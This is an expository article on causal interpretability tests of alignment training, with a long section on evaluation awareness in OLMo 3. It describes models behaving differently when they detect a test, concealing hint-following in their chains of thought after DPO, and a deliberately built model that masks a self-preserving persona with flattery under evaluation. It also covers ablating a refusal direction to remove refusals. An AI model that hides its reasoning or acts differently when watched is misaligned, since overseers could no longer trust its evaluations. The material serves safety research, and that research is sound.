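# Causal tests of how alignment training changes a model's internals

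## The alignment steps and the tools for testing them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. They then train it further to do both. An alignment step is one stage of this further training, meant to make the model more helpful, honest or harmless. Most assistants go through several in a row.

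Researchers can find out how an alignment step changed a model's answers by asking the same questions before and after it. Finding out what the step changed inside the network is harder. A model that stops giving out recipes for poison may have lost the chemistry knowledge, or it may have kept it all and learned to refuse, and its answers to the test questions would look the same either way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Causal tests of alignment training address part of that gap. Researchers read a network's internal numbers, overwrite them, or rerun the training with something changed to try to work out what a particular alignment step altered.

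### From base model to assistant

The usual order is supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by the Allen Institute for AI took a base model through all three stages. The resulting Olmo 3 family of models is convenient to study because the team published nearly everything about it, including the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage. The usual order can be changed, and the team also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model to see what it does without the other two stages.

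Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each update makes every token of the example response a little more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the pretraining objective applied to a much smaller and more selective set of texts. The examples provide good answers to copy but no direct information about which answers to avoid.

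Preference optimisation adds that information. The data are now pairs: for a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a judge preferred and a response $y_l$ that the judge rejected. The older recipe fits a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to these judgments and then uses reinforcement learning to solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

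where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the reward model. The problem above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the chance that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of the two rewards matters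 there, so the awkward prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value in the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model before the step. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference in $g_\theta$ between the two responses, it can fall while the preferred response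 becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls by more.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program that might check the final answer to a maths problem or run code against tests. The model learns only from text it wrote, with no supplied responses to imitate.

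### What there is to measure inside

Nearly all of these models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in common models of eight billion parameters). The vector begins as a code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, often about thirty. Each layer has two parts, and both write to the stream by addition. With $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, and leaving out some normalisation,

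$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention part has several heads, each of which gathers information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at one layer and position.

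Every part of the model adds its output to the same vector, so an experimenter can add something to the stream, remove something, or swap in a value from elsewhere, and the remaining layers will still run. Attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the state that produces the answer only through direct attention to the text or through the positions in between. In a chat model, those positions include the special markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and much of what alignment training changes is found there.

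### Encoded, used, caused

Someone who wants to know what alignment training did to a model that refuses harmful requests could be asking whether its activations encode a request's harmfulness, whether the model uses that information when it refuses, or whether a given alignment step, such as DPO, caused the encoding or the use. People often confuse these questions, but the answers can differ. For example, a base model might encode harmfulness well but not use it, in which case alignment training would have connected an existing representation to refusal rather than created it.

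A probe reads activations without changing them, so it tests whether the model encodes a piece of information. To test whether the model uses that information, experimenters change activations during a run, through steering, ablation or activation patching, and measure the effect on the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between observational and interventional techniques in *PatchLens*. Neither kind can show what a training step caused, because both examine networks that have already been trained. The experimenter needs a training intervention for that, which means repeating the step with one element changed.

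### Reading activations

The simplest thing to read is a direction. Collect activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer and position for two groups of inputs, average each group, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} \mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each combination of layer and marker position after the instruction. They then tested these candidates on a separate validation set and chose as the refusal direction the one that was best at switching refusal off and on while changing little else.

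A linear probe fits its direction to labels. It computes

$$p(\text{property} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b),$$

and the experimenter chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high on activations with the property and low on those without it, then scores the probe on examples it has not seen. The difference in means can also serve as $\mathbf{w}$. *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements, compared the two choices. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports about equal accuracy, but the difference-in-means direction had more influence on the model's outputs when the experimenters intervened along it. The reason is geometric. If some unrelated feature also varies in the data and its direction overlaps with that of truth, the fitted probe tilts away from it to classify better, and so no longer points along truth itself.

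A probe's high accuracy on held-out data is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but poor evidence of anything further, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. One reason is that the experimenter chooses what the probe looks for. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives an example from six open base models and their post-trained versions. Probes on the activations separated German texts by human writers from texts by AI systems well. The models' own answers about who wrote the texts did not separate them well, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Simple word-count classifiers also separated the texts, so the probes' success need not reflect a concept of authorship.

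*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports experiments on how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at positions where swapping the activation transferred the task 0% of the time. The model did rely on the information, but it was spread across many positions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a less extreme gap feature by feature. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, using prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features, they ranked features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 16 features on each list had two in common. Removing features that appeared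 on both of two longer lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe therefore had some effect on the answer, but the probe's weights mostly failed to identify the features the answer depended on. This result comes from one probe in one model, and the size of the gap surely varies.

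### Changing activations

Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}.$$

Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$, the same direction at length one,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{h}.$$

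In two dimensions, if the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and position, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in. In 13 chat models, ablating the refusal direction sharply cut refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones, among them a request for the health benefits of yoga. (The single direction has since turned out to be a simplification: according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different kinds of refusal share a large common component without having one identical direction.)

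Ablation in the wider sense means removing any component, such as a head or a whole layer, and measuring what is lost. However, zero is not a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that an ablated activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and documents a model that produced nonsense after ablation. A model producing nonsense also stops refusing, so experimenters need to check that the output is still coherent. They also need to know what an equally large but arbitrary change would do. Amnesic probing, a 2021 method that deletes the information a probe has found and observes the model's behaviour, includes such a control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this control as deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions and comparing the results.

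Activation patching avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero by writing in a value that the network computed in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the method with prompts about landmarks in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. The researcher repeats this for each layer and position of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so any shift in the output has to do with which landmark it is.

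Patching between prompts uses one model and two inputs. It shows where a trained network handles a distinction, but not how training changed the network. Cross-model patching instead runs two checkpoints on the same input. The experimenter runs the tuned model on a prompt, saves an activation, and writes it into the base model's run on that prompt. The runs differ because of what training changed, so this method is the natural choice for studying alignment steps.

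Moving activations from one model to another requires that the same activation values represent roughly the same thing in both. This seems to hold for a tuned model and its own base. When Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, fitted a rotation between the two models' activations to correct for any mismatch, the average effect across five model families changed only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. Some experimenters move activations between checkpoints and between problems at once. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with arithmetic problems, then subtracting the effect of moving activations between checkpoints on the same problem, which removes any disturbance caused by the change of checkpoint alone.

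To put a number on a patch one needs a measure of behaviour. A common choice is the log-probability margin of a preferred answer over a rejected one, $m = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. The normalised patching effect is the fraction of the difference between the models that the patch makes up:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{base}}}.$$

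A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the measure, and 1 means that the patched base model now matches the tuned one on it. Values can also fall outside this range. The same formula works for patching between prompts, with the two prompts in place of the two models. The measure can also be internal to the model. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to measure how much of an internal direction for following instructions a patch restores.

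Patching every head and neuron in turn takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as each activation $\mathbf{a}$ changes:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}} \;\approx\; (\mathbf{a}_{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{base}})^\top \,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{a}}\bigg|_{\text{base}}.$$

This approximation treats the network as linear around the base run, which works for small changes but is unreliable for large ones. Sun and colleagues apply the same approximation to weights and use it to screen neurons. They reserve exact patches for attention heads and for checking the top candidates.

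A much rougher shortcut is to rank components by the total each one writes towards the output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared such a ranking with patching effects in two reward models and found no useful agreement, with rank correlations of -0.26 and -0.03. A component can write a lot that other components would have supplied anyway.

### One patch, worked through

Suppose that a prompt has two possible one-token answers. The preferred answer has a margin of -1.0 in the base model, so it is about 0.37 times as likely as the rejected one. In the tuned model the margin is +2.0, or about 7.4 times as likely. An experimenter saves the tuned model's residual stream at the output of layer 12, at every position, and writes it into the base model's run. From layer 13 onwards the base model's own weights do the work. The margin comes out at +0.5, and

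$$E = \frac{0.5 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{1.5}{3.0} = 0.5.$$

The patch recovers half the difference. (Half by this measure, that is. Counted by which answer comes out ahead, it recovers all of it, and counted by the preferred answer's share of the two probabilities, about 58%.)

The two runs of the base model differed only in those activations, so the activations caused the difference of 1.5. On this prompt, the tuned model's state at layer 12 contains something that the base model's later layers can turn into a preference for the right answer, even though those layers never went through alignment training. Researchers usually describe such a state as partly sufficient for the behaviour.

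The residual stream at layer 12 is the sum of everything the first twelve layers have written, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch brings along all of that upstream work. So even if patching layer 12 recovers half of the aligned behavior, half of the alignment doesn't necessarily sit in that layer. Training might have changed only layer 3. Repeating the patch one layer earlier tests this. If that patch also recovers half, layer 12 contributed nothing of its own. Sun and colleagues go further and transplant a component's weights instead of its activations, which transfers only what training wrote into that component.

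It also doesn't follow that the tuned model needs this state. To test necessity, the experimenter has to patch the other way, writing the base model's layer-12 state into the tuned model. If the margin drops only from +2.0 to +1.8, the tuned model hardly needed what its first twelve layers had learned, because its later layers can produce most of the preference from the base model's state, recovering 2.8 of the 3.0, or 93%. This 93% and the half recovered by the earlier patch add up to well over 100%, so one can't read these fractions as shares of a total.

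Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, while removing only one leaves it intact. If the behaviour needs both components (an AND gate), restoring only one doesn't bring it back, while removing either one breaks it.

Real networks show both OR and AND patterns. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an OR case, in which restoring part of the second layer's attention brought back a copying behaviour, but removing that attention altogether left the behaviour largely intact. Zhou's measurements are closer to AND. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, giving the base model the tuned model's late layers raised the margin of the tuned model's preferred token by 0.76 logits. When the earlier layers also came from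 the tuned model, the same late layers raised the margin by 2.44 logits. Running only one of these two experiments would give a badly misleading idea of how much the late layers matter.

A result from one prompt also may not hold for others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, recommends combining patching with ablation, held-out families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states. These checks are sensible, and they would turn the 0.5 above into a finding about the model. But if the tuned model had been through three alignment steps, they would not identify which one caused the effect.

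### Which step did it

Comparing public checkpoints can show which training run produced a property, but not which part of that run was responsible. If a developer has released the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, one can run the same probe or the same patch on each and see when the property appears. Suppose it appears between SFT and DPO. In a narrow sense the DPO run produced it, since nothing else changed the weights in between. But the comparison doesn't show that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses caused the change, which is the claim people want to make about DPO. The DPO run also had new prompts and response texts, its own learning rate, and thousands of further updates to a model that one particular SFT run had already shaped. Olmo 3 has separate datasets for each stage, and its developers tried several learning rates and other settings at each.

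The checkpoints don't include a counterfactual, which would be a copy of the same SFT model given the same amount of training on the same responses, but without contrasting them. Without that copy, the evidence about causes is observational, even when researchers use interventions to measure the property at each checkpoint. There is also usually only one run per stage, so no one can tell how much of a change would recur with a different random seed.

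Across seven public descendants of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou measured how strongly a model's late layers depend on its own earlier ones. In one of these families, Tulu, the dependence grows across the three released stages. Zhou does not attribute the increases to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, because the stages are cumulative and differ in too many ways. As a partial check, Zhou trained the same base further on code and on biomedical text. Both runs measurably learned their material, but neither increased the dependence on the common set of prompts, so extra training alone does not explain the effect, though many other explanations remain.

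Changing one part of training while holding the rest fixed tests its effect directly. Zhou fine-tuned two small models to produce answers in four formats, such as plain text or JSON, a structured data format. In one version, an ordinary instruction asked for the format. In the other, the model had to learn a made-up code for it. The source problems, target responses, optimiser and number of updates were identical, so the difference in results can be attributed to the cue. Changing the cue raised the dependence of late layers on earlier ones by 5.56 logits in one model and 4.18 in the other, and the dependence rose in all six pairs of runs. In the first model, the three seeds gave increases of 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1 logits, a threefold spread that a single pair of public checkpoints would not have shown.

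Laubrock's study of authorship judgments is one of the few to address all three questions. Probes showed that the models encode the difference between human and AI texts. In the two models with public checkpoints for each stage, how well the answers distinguished the texts changed during SFT. Patching between checkpoints traced that change, from the middle layers on, to the positions after the text rather than the text itself, which suggests that training had altered how the model reads out the information more than the information itself. Laubrock then repeated a fine-tuning run, adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts and keeping everything else the same. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while the probes at the text positions changed little. A small addition to the training data can therefore determine which way a model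 reads what it already encodes, and correct labels from one kind of text can make the answers worse on another. Outsiders can't rerun this on the original German texts, which Laubrock is not free to share, but a companion analysis of true and false statements, which doesn't include the training study, uses public data.

Experiments like these are small. Zhou trained adapters, compact sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, on 1,928 examples per run. Repeating a full alignment step with one ingredient changed can take far more computation. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about nine days on a cluster with 1,024 graphics processors. Cost is probably the main reason so much of the evidence on what alignment steps cause still comes from comparing checkpoints that someone else has trained.

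## Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3 and the limits of output tests

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. When given a harmful request from a safety benchmark, a model sometimes remarks in its chain of thought that the request looks like a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness, and evaluation awareness itself is the ability to recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising an evaluation, verbalising that recognition and acting on it. Researchers can count remarks and refusals in a model's outputs, but they can't count recognition that the model never puts into words. If an alignment step makes the remarks rarer, the outputs alone therefore don't show whether the model still recognises tests.

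Models' remarks that they might be under evaluation matter to anyone who relies on safety scores. In May 2026 Aranguri and Bloom published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a joint study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They ran open-weight models on about 19 benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each chain of thought considered that it might be part of an evaluation. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), who built on this work in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, report that roughly 3 to 6% of responses did, and that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even with both figures at the top of their ranges, the remarks would add only about one point to a model's overall refusal rate (6% of 18 points). However, newer open-weight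 models make such remarks more often, and this estimate excludes any cases where a model recognizes an evaluation without mentioning it.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. A crude request for a bomb recipe can prompt a model both to refuse and to remark that nobody would ask this in earnest, without either causing the other. Experimenters can check whether the remark affects refusal by adding it to a chain of thought, or deleting it, and letting the model continue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Aranguri and Bloom found a causal effect on refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on the Fortress benchmark, whereas Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects in open-weight reasoning models.

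### Mentions of a test, checkpoint by checkpoint

Aranguri and Bloom also found that Olmo 3.1 32B Think mentions tests nearly twice as often as its predecessor, Olmo 3 32B Think. According to the model cards, the two models share a base model and the data for every later stage, and differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. Comparing them is closer to a training intervention than is usual for public models, although there is only one training run of each.

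Bharadwaj and Kirk used the checkpoints to find out when in training the remarks appear. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts: 100 harmful requests each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 prompts from AgentHarm, which covers misuse of AI agents. They sampled eight responses per prompt, or 3,552 per checkpoint, and reused the earlier study's judging instructions. They also applied the same judge to training data, namely the responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets.

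| Stage | Checkpoints | Mentions of a test by the model | Mentions in the training responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Five, up to step 656,000 | About 1.2% of coherent chains of thought at the end | No figure |
| SFT | Several | High from the first checkpoint, then a mild decline | 21% |
| DPO | One | Sharply lower | 8% of preferred responses, 1.6% of rejected ones |
| RLVR | Ten, from step 50 to step 2,300 | Up about 1.5-fold on average | Responses not public |

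During pretraining, the models mostly learned the format. The share of responses with a properly closed chain of thought rose from 0 to 68%, while remarks about tests stayed rare. During RLVR, the rate of these remarks rose most steeply on Fortress, by 2- to 2.5-fold, although its prompts are the most realistic and draw the fewest remarks. The rates on the five benchmarks also tended to rise and fall together across checkpoints, which suggests a shared tendency.

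A reader of the study found a note in its code repository that listed one judge model for SFT, DPO and RLVR, another for the base model and a third for pretraining. Judges differ in strictness, so a change of judge could have produced part of the jump between pretraining and SFT. The authors replied that the note came from an older report and that the published results use one judge, GPT-5-mini, throughout. If so, a change of judge doesn't explain the jump. The judge may also count passages that don't show evaluation awareness. Some passages in the repository are about a user who may be testing the AI's limits, which is a normal conclusion to draw from a jailbreak attempt, whether or not anyone is running an evaluation.

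A model that makes more of these remarks does not necessarily refuse more often. Bharadwaj and Kirk took Fortress questions that had drawn responses both with and without a remark, and compared the two refusal rates within each question so that differences between prompts would not skew the result. The gap between the two rates seems to grow during RLVR, but the trend is weak because the gap varies so much between checkpoints. SFT shows no clear pattern.

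### What DPO took away

The training data easily explain the SFT result. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example responses, 21% of which mention a test, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same. It is harder to explain why DPO lowers the rate, since the preferred responses mention tests five times as often as the rejected ones. The preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate still falls because only 8% of the preferred responses mention tests, well below the 21% in the SFT data.

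The DPO loss doesn't work that way, as another reader pointed out. It depends on the contrast within each pair, and here the contrast favours the remark. Reduce the model to a single number $p$, its probability of mentioning a test, and ignore everything else about a response. Let preferred responses mention a test with probability $a$ and rejected ones with probability $b$, independently. The loss is then lowest where

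$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit} p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\big(\operatorname{logit} a - \operatorname{logit} b\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.016$, the added term is positive for any $\beta$, so DPO should raise the rate. The SFT share of 21% isn't used in this calculation.

Something missing from the toy model must account for the drop. The preferred responses may differ from the rejected ones in some other way that is associated with fewer remarks, or the pairs outside the shared safety prompts may matter more. Bharadwaj and Kirk also analysed datasets labelled for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but measured RLVR checkpoints with 32 billion parameters. Repeating the DPO run with the remarks edited out of the preferred responses would show what the remarks contribute.

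In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) also found that Olmo 3 discloses less after DPO. They planted a wrong answer in the material around exam questions and recorded whether the model switched to it and whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. They ran 100 questions, 20 times each, on the base model and on the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The SFT model followed hints most often and was the most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noted the conflict with the planted one and wrote that it was giving in. After DPO, the model followed fewer hints but concealed more of those it followed, typically by writing an argument that ended at the planted answer. RLVR reduced hint-following further without restoring the openness.

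This gives some reason to doubt that an influence is gone once the model stops mentioning it. But hints differ from tests, and during RLVR, the last stage, remarks about tests came back in one study while admissions about hints did not come back in the other.

Bharadwaj and Kirk read the written reasoning and not the activations, so their results can't show whether DPO removed the awareness or only the mention of it. Methods that could help have already been used on other models. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) located similar directions and steered along them, which changed how models responded to harmful requests.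 Kroiz, Kocher and Hua give evidence in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* that steering can also alter awareness that a model doesn't verbalise. Applying the same probing and steering methods to Olmo's SFT and DPO checkpoints would test whether the model still encodes and uses the distinction between evaluation and deployment after DPO. The number of remarks about being evaluated isn't a reliable way to predict the result, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness in open models and found that their scores barely correlate.

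Deliberately training models not to mention testing or deployment can have mixed results. Researchers applied DPO only to the chain of thought of two models that others had built to behave differently when tested, using about 500 pairs for each model. In each pair, the preferred text was the rejected text with the remarks about testing or deployment removed.

- A version of Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, had learned to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it recognises an evaluation. With a test cue that never appeared in the DPO data, mentions of a test fell from 22% to almost none. Type hints fell from 14% to 3%, which is below the 6% that the model had shown outside tests.
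- RogueQwen, built on Qwen3-32B, had learned a self-preserving persona that it masks with heavy flattery under test. After two passes through the DPO data, mentions fell from 99% to 67%, but the flattery stayed at 86 to 89%. Even among responses whose reasoning treated the situation as real, the share with flattery rose from 19% to 69%.

RogueQwen's makers had trained it to flatter when tested even with its reasoning off, which probably explains why changing the reasoning didn't affect the habit. Both models are artificial, and the DPO runs did some damage. After two passes, 12% of RogueQwen's responses reached the length limit before finishing.

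The clean result for Nemotron may depend on the method. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) used a Nemotron model with the same kind of type-hint habit but resampled its reasoning until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in ordinary ones. The remaining gap was 65 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

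### The identifiability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the difficulty in general terms. A hidden property is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Here, that property is a hypothesis $\theta$ about how the model behaves in every possible situation. It determines a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that the model takes action $a$ after interaction history $h$, given any cue $z$ that correlates with being under test.

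The argument starts from the premise that evaluators observe behaviour only on a finite set of histories, $\mathcal{H}_E$. This is hard to dispute, since every benchmark has a finite number of test cases.

It then assumes that a model's policy can depend on $z$. The model doesn't need a concept of a test for this, because a benchmark's characteristic formatting is a sufficient cue. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt explicitly signals an evaluation. The model's behaviour diverged when the prompt signalled an evaluation implicitly.

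The remaining premise is that there are two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, whose policies agree everywhere on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and differ somewhere outside it. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses, averaged over the cues. If the responses have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, then $P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$ for every dataset $D$ that the test could produce, so no scoring rule can distinguish the hypotheses.

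The theorem depends almost entirely on that last premise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the dependence on $z$, because a test can't distinguish two policies that agree on it and differ elsewhere, whether or not either responds to test cues. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes an especially bad kind of disagreement plausible, where the policies agree during testing and differ in use. The premise also requires only that a suitable $\theta'$ exists, however unlikely training is to produce it. So the theorem shows that test results alone can't prove alignment, but it gives no reason to think that a particular well-behaved model is behaving well only for the test.

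DPO may have stopped the model from recognizing tests, or only from remarking on them. Both hypotheses fit the transcripts from the 444 prompts. Sampling more responses to those prompts would narrow the error bars but wouldn't help distinguish between the hypotheses.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. If $R$ is the regime, with both regimes equally likely, and the model's action depends on $R$ only through what it observes, $Z$, then

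$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}.$$

$V$ is the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of action, and $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information between the observations and the regime, or how much one reveals about the other. If the observations leak 0.02 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Realistic tests therefore help, but the bound is loose. Lowering it to 2 percentage points requires a hundred times less leakage, or 0.0002 nats.

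Output tests are still necessary, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim otherwise. These tests find concrete failures and put bounds on behaviour within the conditions tested. A harmful answer is a violation whatever happened inside the model, and problems like the harmful compliance that appeared during OLMo 2's DPO are problems with outputs. Behaviour also defines success, because people want alignment training to change what models do. A direction in the activations that separates tests from real use matters to them mainly if it affects behaviour.

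Internal evidence also comes from a finite set of prompts, and as Santos-Grueiro notes, nobody has a settled way to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial rule. Internal evidence can still separate hypotheses that predict the same answers but different activations, such as the two about DPO.

### When outputs change and a probe does not

Outputs can also get worse while a probe's accuracy stays steady. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and then asked for the task that went with one of the names. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a probe for the correct task showed no trend. The probe result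 suggests that the model kept its record of the pairs but used it less well, whereas the outputs alone would have suggested that training was eroding the record.

That reading is uncertain because the comparison covers only a handful of checkpoints from one run. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove that the encoded information stayed constant. In another of their analyses of training on a coding reward, the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint did fall, from 0.864 to 0.792. That drop of 0.072 is nearly as large as the 0.080 drop in the model's accuracy.

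A probe fitted once, on the base model, and never refitted fell much further, to 0.714, because training had changed the activations it relied on. Anyone who trained an evaluation-awareness probe on OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint and ran it unchanged on the DPO checkpoint could mistake a similar drop for a loss of awareness.

When a model answers wrongly but a probe of its activations finds the right answer, the information may still have reached the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example in which the right answer is either 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of -2 when the truth is 0 and -1 when the truth is 1. It picks the higher score, so it always answers 0. But the score for answer 1 shows which answer is right, so reading the scores works as well as any probe of the activations. A fair comparison is between the probe and the model's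 full output probabilities, rather than its top choice. When the researchers made this comparison on a different model, Pythia-1.4B, late in pretraining, they detected no advantage for the activations on the questions the model got wrong.

### Measurements inside frontier models

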